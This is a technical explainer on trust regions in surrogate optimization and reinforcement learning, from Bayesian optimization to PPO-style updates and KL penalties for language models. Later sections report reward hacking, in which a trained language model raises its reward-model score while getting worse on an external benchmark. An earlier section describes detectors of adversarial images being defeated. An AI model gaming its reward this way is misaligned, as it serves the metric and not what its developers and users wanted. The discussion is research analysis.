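*waywiser* (2023), a description of a software package, explains that the threshold is the 75th percentile of the training data's index values plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.2 and 0.6, the threshold is 1.2. The index values come from cross-validation, so a location counts as outside if it is more dissimilar than the points used to test the model. A higher index often goes with a higher error. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes another package that also counts how many training points are within the threshold, which helps to distinguish a well-sampled area from one near a single unusual sample.

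The importance weights come from the model, so they can hide a gap in the data. If water hardly varied in the farmer's trials, the model might give it no weight, and the index would stay low even for a flooded field.

Cross-validation error is an average, which suits a map because the map's locations don't depend on the predictions. But a chemist who screens a million structures and keeps the one with the best prediction faces the optimizer's curse, in which the prediction for the selected structure tends to be too optimistic.

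### When an optimizer searches the accepted region

The support measure is usually a model fitted to data, like the surrogate, so it also makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly accepts only one foreign input in 10,000, which would be an excellent result in an ordinary test. An optimizer that evaluates a million foreign inputs will still find about 100 that are accepted, and it returns the one with the highest predicted value.

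An optimizer can leave the data's support even if the density model is exactly right. Suppose the data are 50,000 samples with 3,072 independent inputs, each from a standard Gaussian, and the surrogate's prediction rises with the first input alone. If we require a likelihood at least as high as that of a typical data point, the optimizer must stay within about 55.4 units of the center. The optimizer then sets the first input to 55.4 and the rest to zero, although the first input rarely goes above 4 in the data.

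This point's likelihood is typical, so a typicality test would also accept it. Its leverage and its distance to the nearest data point are ordinary too, because a standard Gaussian looks the same in every direction.

A box would exclude that point. But if the prediction rises with the average of all the inputs, the optimizer sets every input to 1. Each value is ordinary on its own, so the box and the other measures all accept the point, even though the average in the data hardly ever exceeds 0.08. A convex hull would exclude both points, but also almost every new sample from the same Gaussian.

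Security researchers have studied this problem in image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier, including one that estimated density from the network's features. They defeated all ten by searching for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. An ordinary optimizer similarly favors points that the support measure wrongly accepts when their predicted values are high.

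The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Kim and Yoon use fixed collections of images. Like random test points, these are an easier test than an optimizer's search. A measure that confuses cats with dogs in fixed images is unlikely to protect much against an optimizer that searches for the measure's errors.

### How to validate a support measure

The support measure has to identify where the surrogate's error is too large, and a good AUROC on foreign datasets doesn't show that it can. The most direct check is to compare its scores with the surrogate's errors on held-out data. Holding out random points makes the check too easy, since most of them have close neighbors in the remaining data. It is better to hold out whole clusters, or all the best designs, because the optimizer will move toward designs like those. Both the surrogate and the support measure then have to be refitted without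 the held-out data.

The next step is to run the optimizer against the measure, obtain the true value at each point it returns, and look at the largest errors as well as the average. If 300 independent points all have errors within the stated bound, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of points produced this way would exceed it. Runs that end at the same point count as one test. The result applies only to that combination of surrogate, support measure and optimizer, so a more powerful optimizer needs new tests.

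Searching for failures also helps. One way is to train two surrogates separately and look for accepted points where their predictions differ most, though both could be wrong in the same way. When new measurements are impossible, engineers can practice on a simulation with known true values. They can plant a region outside the data where the surrogate's predictions are too favorable, as Kaizer did with a critical heat flux model, and see whether the optimizer reaches it.

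These tests will often lead people to tighten the threshold. The final error estimate then has to come from fresh points, as after any calibration.

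## Trust regions that move as the model is checked

If people can measure the true function during the search, they can use a moving trust region instead of a fixed boundary around the existing data.

### The classical algorithm

In 1998, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, set out the classical version, which repeats these steps:

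1. Build a model m of the true function f around the current point x. The usual choice is a quadratic based on the slope and curvature of f at x.
2. Find the step s with the best predicted value, among steps no longer than the radius δ.
3. Measure f at x + s.
4. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted one: **r = [f(x + s) − f(x)] / [m(x + s) − f(x)]**
5. Move to x + s if f is better there. Otherwise stay at x.
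6. Resize the region. If r is below about 0.10, cut the radius to a fraction of the step just tried. If r is above about 0.75, enlarge the radius, up to a fixed maximum. Otherwise set it to the length of the step.

The test is one-sided. If f improves far more than the model predicted, r is above 1 and the region grows, even though the model was inaccurate.

The farmer can use this method by running new trials. We'll use a straight line for m because a quadratic would match this farmer's profit exactly and leave nothing to correct. At each new dose, the farmer runs a second trial at a nearby dose to measure the slope. The search starts at a dose of 1, the edge of the old data, with a radius of 0.4. The radius doubles after a good prediction and halves after a bad one.

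| Current dose | Slope | Radius | Proposed dose | Predicted gain | Actual gain | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 | accept, double radius |
| 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.33 | accept, keep radius |
| 2.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −1.00 | reject, halve radius |
| 2.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | reject, halve radius |
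| 2.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | accept, keep radius |

The second proposal overshoots the best dose, the next two overshoot it in the other direction, and the fifth reaches it. The search takes seven new trials, three of them to measure slopes, and the farmer never tries a dose near 5, where the unrestricted search went by following the original line.

These trials have no noise. If each result had a standard deviation of 0.05, the farmer couldn't tell whether the last step gained or lost 0.01, and r would be meaningless.

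### Why value and slope have to match at the center

The algorithm can respond to a bad prediction only by shrinking the region, so the model has to become reliable when the region is small enough. For a very short step, the actual gain is roughly the true slope times s, and the predicted gain is the model's slope times s. If the model has the right value and slope at x, and the slope isn't zero, r approaches 1 as the step shrinks, so some step will eventually succeed.

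Suppose the farmer, at a dose of 2.2, used a line with the original slope of 0.75 instead of the true −0.1. The farmer would try a higher dose every time, and every step would fail. As the region shrank to nothing, r would approach −0.1/0.75, or about −0.13, and the farmer would be stuck at a dose that isn't the best. The slope doesn't have to be exact, though. At a dose of 1, the true slope is 0.5, so the same line would give an r of about 0.67 for short steps, which is good enough.

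An error in the model's value causes a different failure. If the model is 0.1 too high at the center, it predicts a gain of about 0.1 even for a tiny step. The actual gain shrinks toward zero as the step does, so the ratio of actual to predicted gain also goes to zero.

A theorem by Powell from 1975 gives conditions under which the search approaches a *stationary point*, where the slope is zero in every direction. For a minimization problem, f must have a lower bound and a uniformly continuous gradient, and the model's curvature must stay within a fixed limit. Each step must also have a predicted improvement of at least

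**κ‖g‖ · min(δ, ‖g‖/C)**

where g is the gradient of f at the current point, and κ and C are positive constants that stay the same throughout the search. This means that each step must achieve some fixed fraction of the improvement available from a simple step in the steepest direction. The optimizer therefore doesn't have to find the best point in the region, only a reasonably good one.

Under these conditions, the gradient gets as close to zero as we like at some points along the path. If the algorithm accepts a step only when r exceeds a small positive number, the gradient converges to zero. The theorem holds for any starting point, but it doesn't determine which stationary point the search will approach or guarantee that it will be a good one.

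### Cheap simulations corrected by expensive ones

Engineers had long optimized fast approximations of slow simulations, using *move limits* to keep each step short. They set these limits by intuition, and Alexandrov and colleagues knew of no proof that such methods converge. They pointed out that the trust-region proof works for any approximation, quadratic or not, whose value and gradient match the simulation's at the center of the trust region and whose curvature stays bounded. The optimizer can then take many steps on the approximation before it runs the simulation again.

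They also suggest using r to choose between models. A low ratio may mean that the next step needs a more accurate model instead of a smaller region, and a very good ratio may mean that a model that takes less compute would be enough.

A cheap simulation rarely matches an expensive one at the center, so engineers correct it. One method starts with the ratio of the two:

**β(x) = f(x) / f_cheap(x)**

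The engineer calculates the value and gradient of β at the current point, uses them to form a linear approximation β_c(x), and takes β_c(x) · f_cheap(x) as the model. This model has the right value and gradient at that point, provided that f_cheap isn't zero there.

In the farmer example, the low-fidelity model is the old line, 0.75x. At a dose of 1, β is 1 and its slope is −1/3, so β_c(x) = (4 − x)/3. The corrected model is 0.75x(4 − x)/3, which simplifies to x − x²/4, the true profit. The value and slope at one dose are enough to recover the true profit exactly only because β is a straight line in this example.

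In *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization*, Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues (2000) tested this correction on a wing section with a flap, at 75% of the speed of sound. They wanted to minimize drag by changing the wing section's angle and the flap's vertical position. The slower simulation included the air's viscosity and took about 21 minutes per run, plus 21 to 42 minutes to calculate the gradient. The faster one ignored viscosity and took about 23 seconds, plus 70 to 100 seconds for the gradient.

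For this problem, the fast simulation's drag tended to fall in the directions where the accurate simulation's drag rose, so minimizing it alone would have made the design worse. The correction at the starting point reversed this trend, and the search reached the solution in two steps.

An ordinary optimizer needed 14 slow drag calculations and 13 slow gradient calculations, which took about 12 hours. The trust-region method needed three of each and took 2.41 hours. Drag fell by about 13%.

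This is a fivefold saving on one problem with two design variables, which the researchers chose so they could plot the results. In their earlier tests on a wing and an airfoil, where the faster model was the same simulation on a coarser grid, the saving was about threefold. If the corrected model is accurate only very close to the center of the trust region, the method has to run the full simulation at every step and saves nothing.

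### Trust regions for problems with many inputs

*Bayesian optimization* is a common way to search when each measurement takes a lot of time or money and gradients are unavailable. Its surrogate is usually a *Gaussian process*, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. The optimizer measures a point that looks good or informative, updates the surrogate and repeats.

With many inputs, nearly all of the space is far from any measurement, so the model's uncertainty is high almost everywhere and the optimizer uses its evaluations to explore. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with TuRBO, a method that searches inside a box around the best point found so far. Its Gaussian process also handles noisy measurements better than the simple models in older trust-region methods.

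The box is longer in directions where the function changes slowly. If L is the base side length and λᵢ is the distance over which the function varies along input i, the side for that input is

**Lᵢ = λᵢL / (λ₁λ₂…λ_d)^(1/d)**

For two inputs with L = 0.4 and λ values of 1 and 4, the sides are 0.2 and 0.8. The area is still L², or 0.16.

TuRBO doubles L after several measurements in a row improve on the best value and halves it after a longer run of failures, instead of using the ratio test. In the settings that *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) lists, L starts at 0.8 (where 1 is the full range of an input) and doubles after three successes. If L falls below 0.5⁷ (about 0.008), which takes seven halvings from the initial size, TuRBO abandons the region and starts a new one.

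Counting successes is a weaker check on the model than the ratio test. The region can grow while the predictions are poor, as long as the search keeps finding better points. It can also shrink when the model is accurate, because there is no better point nearby.

TuRBO can also run several regions at once, each with its own surrogate. To choose a point, it draws one random function from each surrogate, consistent with that region's data, and measures at the point where the lowest value across all the functions occurs. Promising regions therefore get more of the measurements.

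On a robot-pushing problem with 14 inputs, TuRBO reached an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 measurements. An earlier method had a reported median of 8.3 after 30,000. Eriksson and colleagues found that TuRBO beat the alternatives on most of their test problems, which had up to 200 inputs.

### What comparisons from 2025 and 2026 found

More recent work supports local search but gives less support to the idea that TuRBO works because its model is accurate inside the box. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) studied why some simple methods without trust regions do well on problems with hundreds or thousands of inputs. Far from the data, the function that scores candidate points is almost flat, so an optimizer that starts from random points can't improve them and ends up searching at random. Some methods avoid this by also starting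 from copies of the best points with about 20 inputs changed. The evidence suggests that, with around 1,000 inputs, good results come from this local search rather than from a well-fitted surrogate.

Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, went further and used a linear surrogate. An ordinary linear surrogate always sends the search to the edge of the allowed range, as the farmer's line did. Mapping the inputs onto a sphere removes this tendency, and the linear model then matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs, in a comparison that included TuRBO.

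They also found that the linear model was generally less accurate than a standard Gaussian process on points spread over the whole space, but about equally accurate on the points that an optimizer visited next. This may be because the optimizer stays in a small area where a linear function is a good approximation, which is also why the classical algorithm works.

But a small box doesn't guarantee a sensible surrogate. Tang and Paulson (2026) point out in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* that the typical distance between two points in a box grows with L√d, where L is the length of a side and d is the number of inputs. In 100 dimensions, random points in a box with sides of 0.8 are about 3.3 apart. If the Gaussian process assumes that the function varies over a distance of 0.5, it treats these points as almost unrelated and learns little from them. In a very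 small box, the same assumption can make the surrogate too smooth. Their version of TuRBO adjusts the assumed distance to the number of inputs and the size of the box. It beat the original and two methods without trust regions on three test functions, each with 50 and 100 inputs, and on a rover path-planning problem with 60.

A newer comparison gave mixed results. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, tested a method that searches the whole space and assumes the function varies over the same distance along every input. TuRBO got the best median result on one of three standard test functions with 100 inputs, and the ranking of methods varied across six more realistic problems.

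Most of these comparisons allowed 1,000 measurements or fewer, while Eriksson and colleagues designed TuRBO for budgets of many thousands. Papenmeier and colleagues warn that some popular benchmarks have a simple structure that favors smooth surrogates. An explicit trust region is one good way to search locally, but the recent results don't show that it is necessary.

### How far the region can travel

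A fixed boundary around the farmer's old data loses 0.25 in profit however long the search runs. The trust region starts at the edge of the same data but ends at the true optimum, so it loses no profit in the end. It gets there in steps no longer than 0.8, and it can keep moving because each trial produces new data where it is needed for the next step.

This only works if people can afford the measurements and survive the bad ones. A rejected step still takes place: the algorithm discards the point only after somebody has measured it. In a simulation, that wastes some computing time. In flight-envelope expansion, it could be fatal. The radius limits the length of a step, not the harm it can do. If the farmer's crop died at any dose above 2.1, the trial at 2.2 would have killed it. (Reinforcement learning uses the same idea when it limits how far each update can change a policy.)

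The search can also stop at the wrong peak. Suppose profit had a second peak of 3 at a dose of 4.5, with losses in between. The farmer would still stop at 2, where the slope is zero, and earn 2 less than at the best dose. The measured slopes and ratios wouldn't reveal the other peak. Restarts and multiple regions help, but they can't cover much of a large space. With 60 inputs, a box that spans 0.8 of each input's range contains less than two millionths of the total volume.

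Finally, the ratio test compares the model only with the function people treat as true. In the airfoil study, that function was another simulation, with its own simplified treatment of turbulence. If both simulations underestimate drag for some unusual shape, the ratio can be close to 1 while the real drag is much higher. The region would then grow, and the optimizer would move toward the error faster. Engineers who use a simulation as the reference therefore still need a fixed limit that keeps the search inside that simulation's validation domain.

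## KL-constrained policy updates

In reinforcement learning, the optimizer searches for a policy with a high *return*, the expected total reward from running it. Measuring a policy's return requires running it, and doing this for every candidate would take too long. Trust-region methods instead collect a batch of data with the current policy, use it to estimate how good nearby policies would be, and limit how far the update can move from the current policy. They then collect new data with the updated policy and repeat.

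### Why the old policy's data can mislead

A new policy changes the situations it will face later. Suppose a delivery robot makes two trips a day and can take a shortcut on each. Each shortcut saves one minute, but taking it twice in a day drains the battery and causes a four-minute delay. The old policy takes the shortcut on a random 10% of trips.

In the old data, when the robot takes the shortcut on one trip, it takes the shortcut on the other only 10% of the time, so each shortcut appears to save 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 minutes. If a new policy takes the shortcut with probability q on both trips, the daily gain estimated from the old data is 1.2(q − 0.1) minutes. But under the new policy the robot will more often start its second trip with a partly drained battery, so the true gain is smaller by 4(q − 0.1)² minutes.

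| New probability q | Gain estimated from old data | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.08 | −2.16 |

An optimizer that used the estimate would take every shortcut. A support constraint wouldn't prevent this, because the old data include some days with two shortcuts. The estimate is wrong because it depends on those days staying rare.

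With only two trips, we could correct the estimate by weighting each recorded day by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the old one. Over long sequences of actions, these weights become so large that a few sequences dominate the estimate. If the new policy is just 1% more likely to take each of 1,000 recorded actions, that sequence gets a weight of about 21,000.

### The surrogate and its guarantee

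Let μ be the old policy, π the new one, and η the return, which weights a reward k steps in the future by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The *advantage* A(s, a) is the expected gain in return from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, rather than following the old policy from state s onward.

Suppose we follow the new policy for one step and then switch back to the old one. The expected gain is the advantage of that one action. Switching back a step later adds the advantage of the next action, discounted by γ. If we never switch back, the gains add up to the *performance difference identity*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

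**η(π) − η(μ) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A(s, a)]**, with states and actions from the new policy

This is exact, but it requires the states that the new policy will visit. The surrogate uses the old policy's states instead and reweights the recorded actions:

**L(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) × A(s, a)]**, with states and actions from the old policy

When the two policies are the same, L has the same value and slope as the true gain. Classical trust-region methods place the same condition on a model at the center of the region.

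The surrogate's error grows with d, the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the guarantee as

**η(π) − η(μ) ≥ L(π) − [2ξγ/(1 − γ)²] × d²**

where ξ is the largest advantage, positive or negative. The distance is squared because the error needs two changes at once. The new policy has to visit different states, and it also has to act differently in them. The robot's error of 4(q − 0.1)² has the same form.

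To see how strict this is, let γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1. Then the surrogate gain is at most 200d, and the penalty is 19,800d².

| Largest distance d | Highest possible surrogate gain | Penalty | Highest guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.010 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.020 | 4.00 | 7.92 | none |

The guaranteed gain peaks at about 0.5 near d = 0.005 and disappears once d reaches about 0.01, which means the policy has changed about 1% of its choices in some state.

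Even these figures are too high, because the 2 in the formula should be a 4. The average advantage in a state can change by up to 2ξd, and the visit frequencies can change by up to 2γd/(1 − γ) in total, so the product of the two bounds has a factor of 4. Some two-state problems with γ = 0.4 violate the version with a 2. The KL-divergence version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) also has a 4. The correction halves the peak gain and both distances.

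### TRPO limits the average change

Schulman, Levine and colleagues turned this theory into a practical algorithm, TRPO, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). The theoretical penalty is so large that it would allow only tiny steps, so TRPO maximizes the surrogate subject to a limit instead:

**average over the old policy's states of KL(old‖new) ≤ δ**

In theory, the KL divergence between the old and new policies should be limited at the worst state, but checking every state is infeasible. TRPO limits the average divergence instead, which is easier to estimate from samples, as *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) notes. TRPO also keeps the limit, δ, fixed instead of resizing the trust region after each step.

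TRPO limits the average KL divergence across states, which doesn't guarantee that every update improves the policy. The average can stay small even when the policy changes drastically in a rare state. If a state accounts for one in 1,000 of the old policy's visits, an average limit of 0.01 permits a KL divergence of up to 10 there. An action the old policy always took in that state could drop to a probability of about 0.00005. The new policy may also visit that state much more often than the old one did.

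*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) showed that an average KL limit of δ still gives a weaker guarantee, a cap on how much the return can fall in one update. The cap is √(2δ)γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 1,400M. The cap adds nothing at these settings, because the performance difference identity already rules out a fall of more than 100M.

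The case for TRPO is mostly empirical. Achiam and colleagues report that its updates usually improve the policy, even with KL limits much looser than the theory supports.

### PPO clips the incentive to move

TRPO's constrained problem is expensive to solve for a large neural network. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, PPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It uses the ratio r = π(a|s)/μ(a|s) for each recorded action and maximizes the average of

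**min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )**

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action has an advantage of 2. Its term rises from 2 to 2.4 as the ratio goes from 1 to 1.2, then stays at 2.4, so making the action more likely brings no further reward. For an action with a negative advantage, the reward for making it less likely stops at a ratio of 0.8. If an update has moved a ratio the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so PPO can still correct the mistake.

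PPO's clipping removes the incentive to move further but doesn't stop the policy from moving. At the start of each batch every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect on the first step, however large it is. Because all actions share the network's parameters, an update for one action can also push another action's ratio further outside the interval. Once that action's term has been clipped, it doesn't pull the ratio back. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) cites several empirical studies in which ratios left the intended range.

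PPO also checks only the actions in the data. The total variation distance in a state is half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions, so one recorded action gives a very noisy estimate of it. Even if every ratio in every state stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the distance could reach 0.1, ten times the value at which the guarantee in the example vanished.

### Rare and common tokens

PPO and its variants became the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. At each step, the model's action is to choose the next token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of which are very unlikely at any given point.

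Qi and colleagues argue that ratios are a poor measure of change in this setting. In their example, one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and another's falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The table assumes that the advantage favors each change. The last two columns compare only the chosen token with all the others combined.

| Change in probability | Ratio | PPO with ε = 0.2 | Probability moved | KL(old‖new) |
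|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | clips | 0.0099 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | allows | 0.19 | 0.18 |

PPO clips the first change and allows the second, although the second moves 19 times as much probability.

Developers usually generate text with one program and train the model with another, and small numerical errors make the two calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. For rare tokens, these differences can change the probability ratio between the new and old policies a lot before any training has happened.

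PPO can clip tokens that matter for learning. Qi and colleagues found that the tokens clipped most often while a model learned to solve math problems included many numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". When they stopped clipping tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the model learned faster.

### A bound and a rule for language models

The original bound doesn't work for language models because developers usually don't discount rewards, and dividing by 1 − γ then means dividing by zero. Qi and colleagues derive two replacements for responses of up to T tokens, where ξ is now the largest possible reward, positive or negative:

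**true gain ≥ surrogate gain − 2ξT(T − 1)d²**

**true gain ≥ surrogate gain − 4ξS**

Here d is again the largest distance in any state, and S is the expected sum of the distances over a whole response.

For a 1,000-token response and ξ = 1, the first bound's guarantee vanishes at d = 0.001. The second bound penalizes long responses less, but it cannot guarantee an improvement, because the surrogate gain is at most 2ξS and the penalty is at least 4ξS.

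Their algorithm, DPPO, replaces PPO's test of the ratio with a test of the divergence. It ignores a token's contribution to the update if two conditions hold:

1. The update would move the token's probability further from its old value.
2. The divergence between the old and new distributions already exceeds a threshold.

Calculating the divergence over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses only the sampled token. It estimates total variation as |π(a|s) − μ(a|s)|, shown in the table as the probability moved. This estimate can be much too low. For example, if the sampled token keeps a probability of 0.5 while the remaining 0.5 moves from one token to another, the estimate is zero but the true distance is 0.5. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens would usually capture this shift, but it performed about the same in tests.

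With a KL threshold of 0.05, DPPO allows the rare token's probability to rise but blocks the common token's fall. With total variation, a threshold of 0.15 also blocks that fall of 0.19, but the threshold of 0.2 that Qi and colleagues used in four of their five large experiments would allow it. Both total variation thresholds are over 100 times the distance at which the guarantee vanished for 1,000 tokens. The theory explains why the divergence matters, but its guarantee doesn't cover these updates.

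### What the DPPO experiments found

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually solve nearly all of them in training. DPPO did, while methods with no trust region improved and then collapsed.

The training collapse seems to come from a small number of very large changes in token probability. In an experiment with an unstable method, blocking only the updates that had cut a token's probability by at least 0.5 in a response with a below-average reward was enough to keep training stable. These made up no more than 0.5% of updates. Blocking only cuts of 0.8 or more was not enough to keep training stable.

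It also matters which probabilities the new policy is compared with. Many programs recalculate the old policy's probabilities with the training software instead of using the ones recorded when the model generated the text. When Qi and colleagues switched DPPO to recalculated probabilities and changed nothing else, training collapsed.

The DPPO paper then reports results for larger models trained in five setups and tested on AIME, a high-school math competition. The main comparison was with GRPO, a form of PPO that estimates the advantage by comparing each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. DPPO learned faster and finished with better scores in all five setups.

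### Other rules and where they disagree

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, enforce a KL limit on every token. If an update moves the distribution for a token too far, TROLL replaces it with the closest distribution inside the limit. The result is a blend of the two policies:

**blended probability ∝ old^(w/(w+1)) × new^(1/(w+1))**

TROLL calculates the weight w that just satisfies the limit. For example, suppose the old policy picks A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, the update changes both probabilities to 0.5, and the limit is about 0.09. Then w is 1, and the blended policy picks A with probability 0.75 and B with 0.25. TROLL limits KL(new‖old), the opposite direction from TRPO.

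The blend exists only during training. The network's own output can still exceed the limit, so TROLL adds a penalty that pulls it toward the blend. The limit therefore holds exactly for the blended policy but not for the model that generates the next batch. Becker and colleagues report success rates roughly 3 to 10 percentage points higher on math and 7 to 18 points higher on code than with clipping.

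Several methods from 2026 replace clipping's sudden cutoff with a gradual penalty. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) uses the penalty (r − 1)² from *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024). Its method matched GRPO's accuracy on reasoning problems and stayed stable with more passes over each batch. GRPO became unstable at about 8 passes and had collapsed by 16 in most setups.

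Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, tested the same ratio penalty and found it generally unstable, especially with low-precision arithmetic. Their own method, DRPO, penalizes the change in probability instead. Past a boundary, it pushes the token's probability back, whereas DPPO only stops pushing it away. DRPO matched or beat every alternative in their six settings. (They give the boundary as 12.5, which can't be a change in probability because no such change exceeds 1. It may be the strength of the penalty.)

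Both results could be right, because the two groups used different models and numerical precision. Çağatan and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, while Yao and colleagues trained models with up to 35 billion. Low precision also increases the numerical errors that distort ratios.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps clipping but varies its width. With a fixed ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.08 can rise only to 0.096. BandPO instead calculates the widest interval that a chosen divergence limit allows for each token. With TRPO's KL divergence and a limit of 0.1, the same token could rise to about 0.25. With total variation, the interval would be the same as in the simplest version of DPPO.

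In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead vary the upper limit on the probability ratio with the advantage. If only one of eight responses to a problem is correct, its probability can rise further than that of a correct response to an easy problem. In the version that clips individual tokens, the upper limit falls from 1.28 when one response is correct to 1.2 when all eight are. They argue that the best update within a KL limit also raises the probability of responses with larger advantages by more.

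Yao and colleagues favor keeping the boundary the same for every advantage value. When they removed the term that does this, accuracy fell and training became unstable. But they tested a gradual penalty whose boundary could vary widely, while Jia and colleagues vary a clipping limit within a narrow range. Neither group tested the other's method.

Researchers also disagree about which limit to loosen. Jia and colleagues loosen only the upper one. In Qi and colleagues' tests on rare tokens, loosening both limits worked best. Loosening only the upper limit brought little benefit, while loosening only the lower one sped up early learning, but performance later fell.

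Whether a trust region is needed at all depends on the setting. In some of Yao and colleagues' tests, the unrestricted surrogate objective did well, and clipping made the results worse. In three of the six settings, however, accuracy fell during training with the unrestricted objective, in one case from 25% to 17%.

Most of this evidence comes from math problems, and each paper tests a method its own authors proposed. The experiments are good evidence that clipping is a crude limit, but they don't establish what should replace it.

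### A better policy for the wrong reward

Limiting each update helps keep the surrogate's estimate of the return accurate, but the return depends on the reward the developers specified. If the delivery robot's reward includes minutes saved but not near misses with pedestrians, a policy that drives dangerously can satisfy every bound described here. Simulator errors also go unnoticed, as in the airfoil example, because the new data come from the same simulator.

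Qi and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model on scores from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. They also tested the trained model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses. After 150 steps of DPPO, the average reward was 51.3, and the model's length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59.4% to 80.9%. After 450 steps, the reward had risen to 70.3, but the later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute this to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what people wanted.

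GRPO reached a reward of only 45.2 after the same 450 steps. With a more efficient trust region, an optimizer can raise the reward faster, but it may also find the reward model's mistakes sooner.

Gentler updates may reduce some of this exploitation. Judges often favor longer responses, so Çağatan and colleagues also measured a length-adjusted win rate. It was 11.3% with their ratio penalty and 7.3% with a clipping method, while the unadjusted rate was slightly lower with the penalty. The model trained with the penalty seems to have relied less on length to win. But the penalty doesn't distinguish mistaken rewards from correct ones, so it can't specifically avoid the mistaken ones.

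Many small updates can also add up to a large change. If every update keeps every ratio at or below 1.2, a token's probability can still rise from 0.0001 to above 0.5 in 47 updates. With DPPO's threshold of 0.2, three updates could be enough. Each new batch comes from the latest policy, so the region moves with it, and these rules don't limit the total distance from where training began. Limiting that distance requires comparing each new policy with a fixed model.

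## KL penalties toward a fixed reference model

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually keep a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, called the *reference model*. They often use it to generate the responses that people compare when building the reward model. People have therefore mostly checked the reward model on the kind of text the reference model produces. To keep the policy near that text, training maximizes

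**average reward − β × KL(policy‖reference)**

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

### How the penalty reshapes the reference

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of response y, π(y) the policy's probability, and R(y) the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

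R(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, this rearranges to

**π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z**

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all responses. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows, maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the policy to π\*.

A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. The optimum therefore stays inside the reference's exact support. But language models normally give every string of tokens some positive probability, so this excludes almost nothing. Suppose one response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0:

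| β | exp(1/β) | Probability under π\* | KL(π\*‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.0724 | about 1 million | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the response from rare to nearly certain, so a penalty that is slightly too weak can fail completely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in practice. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, a fixed penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that strategy stopped the model from learning at all.

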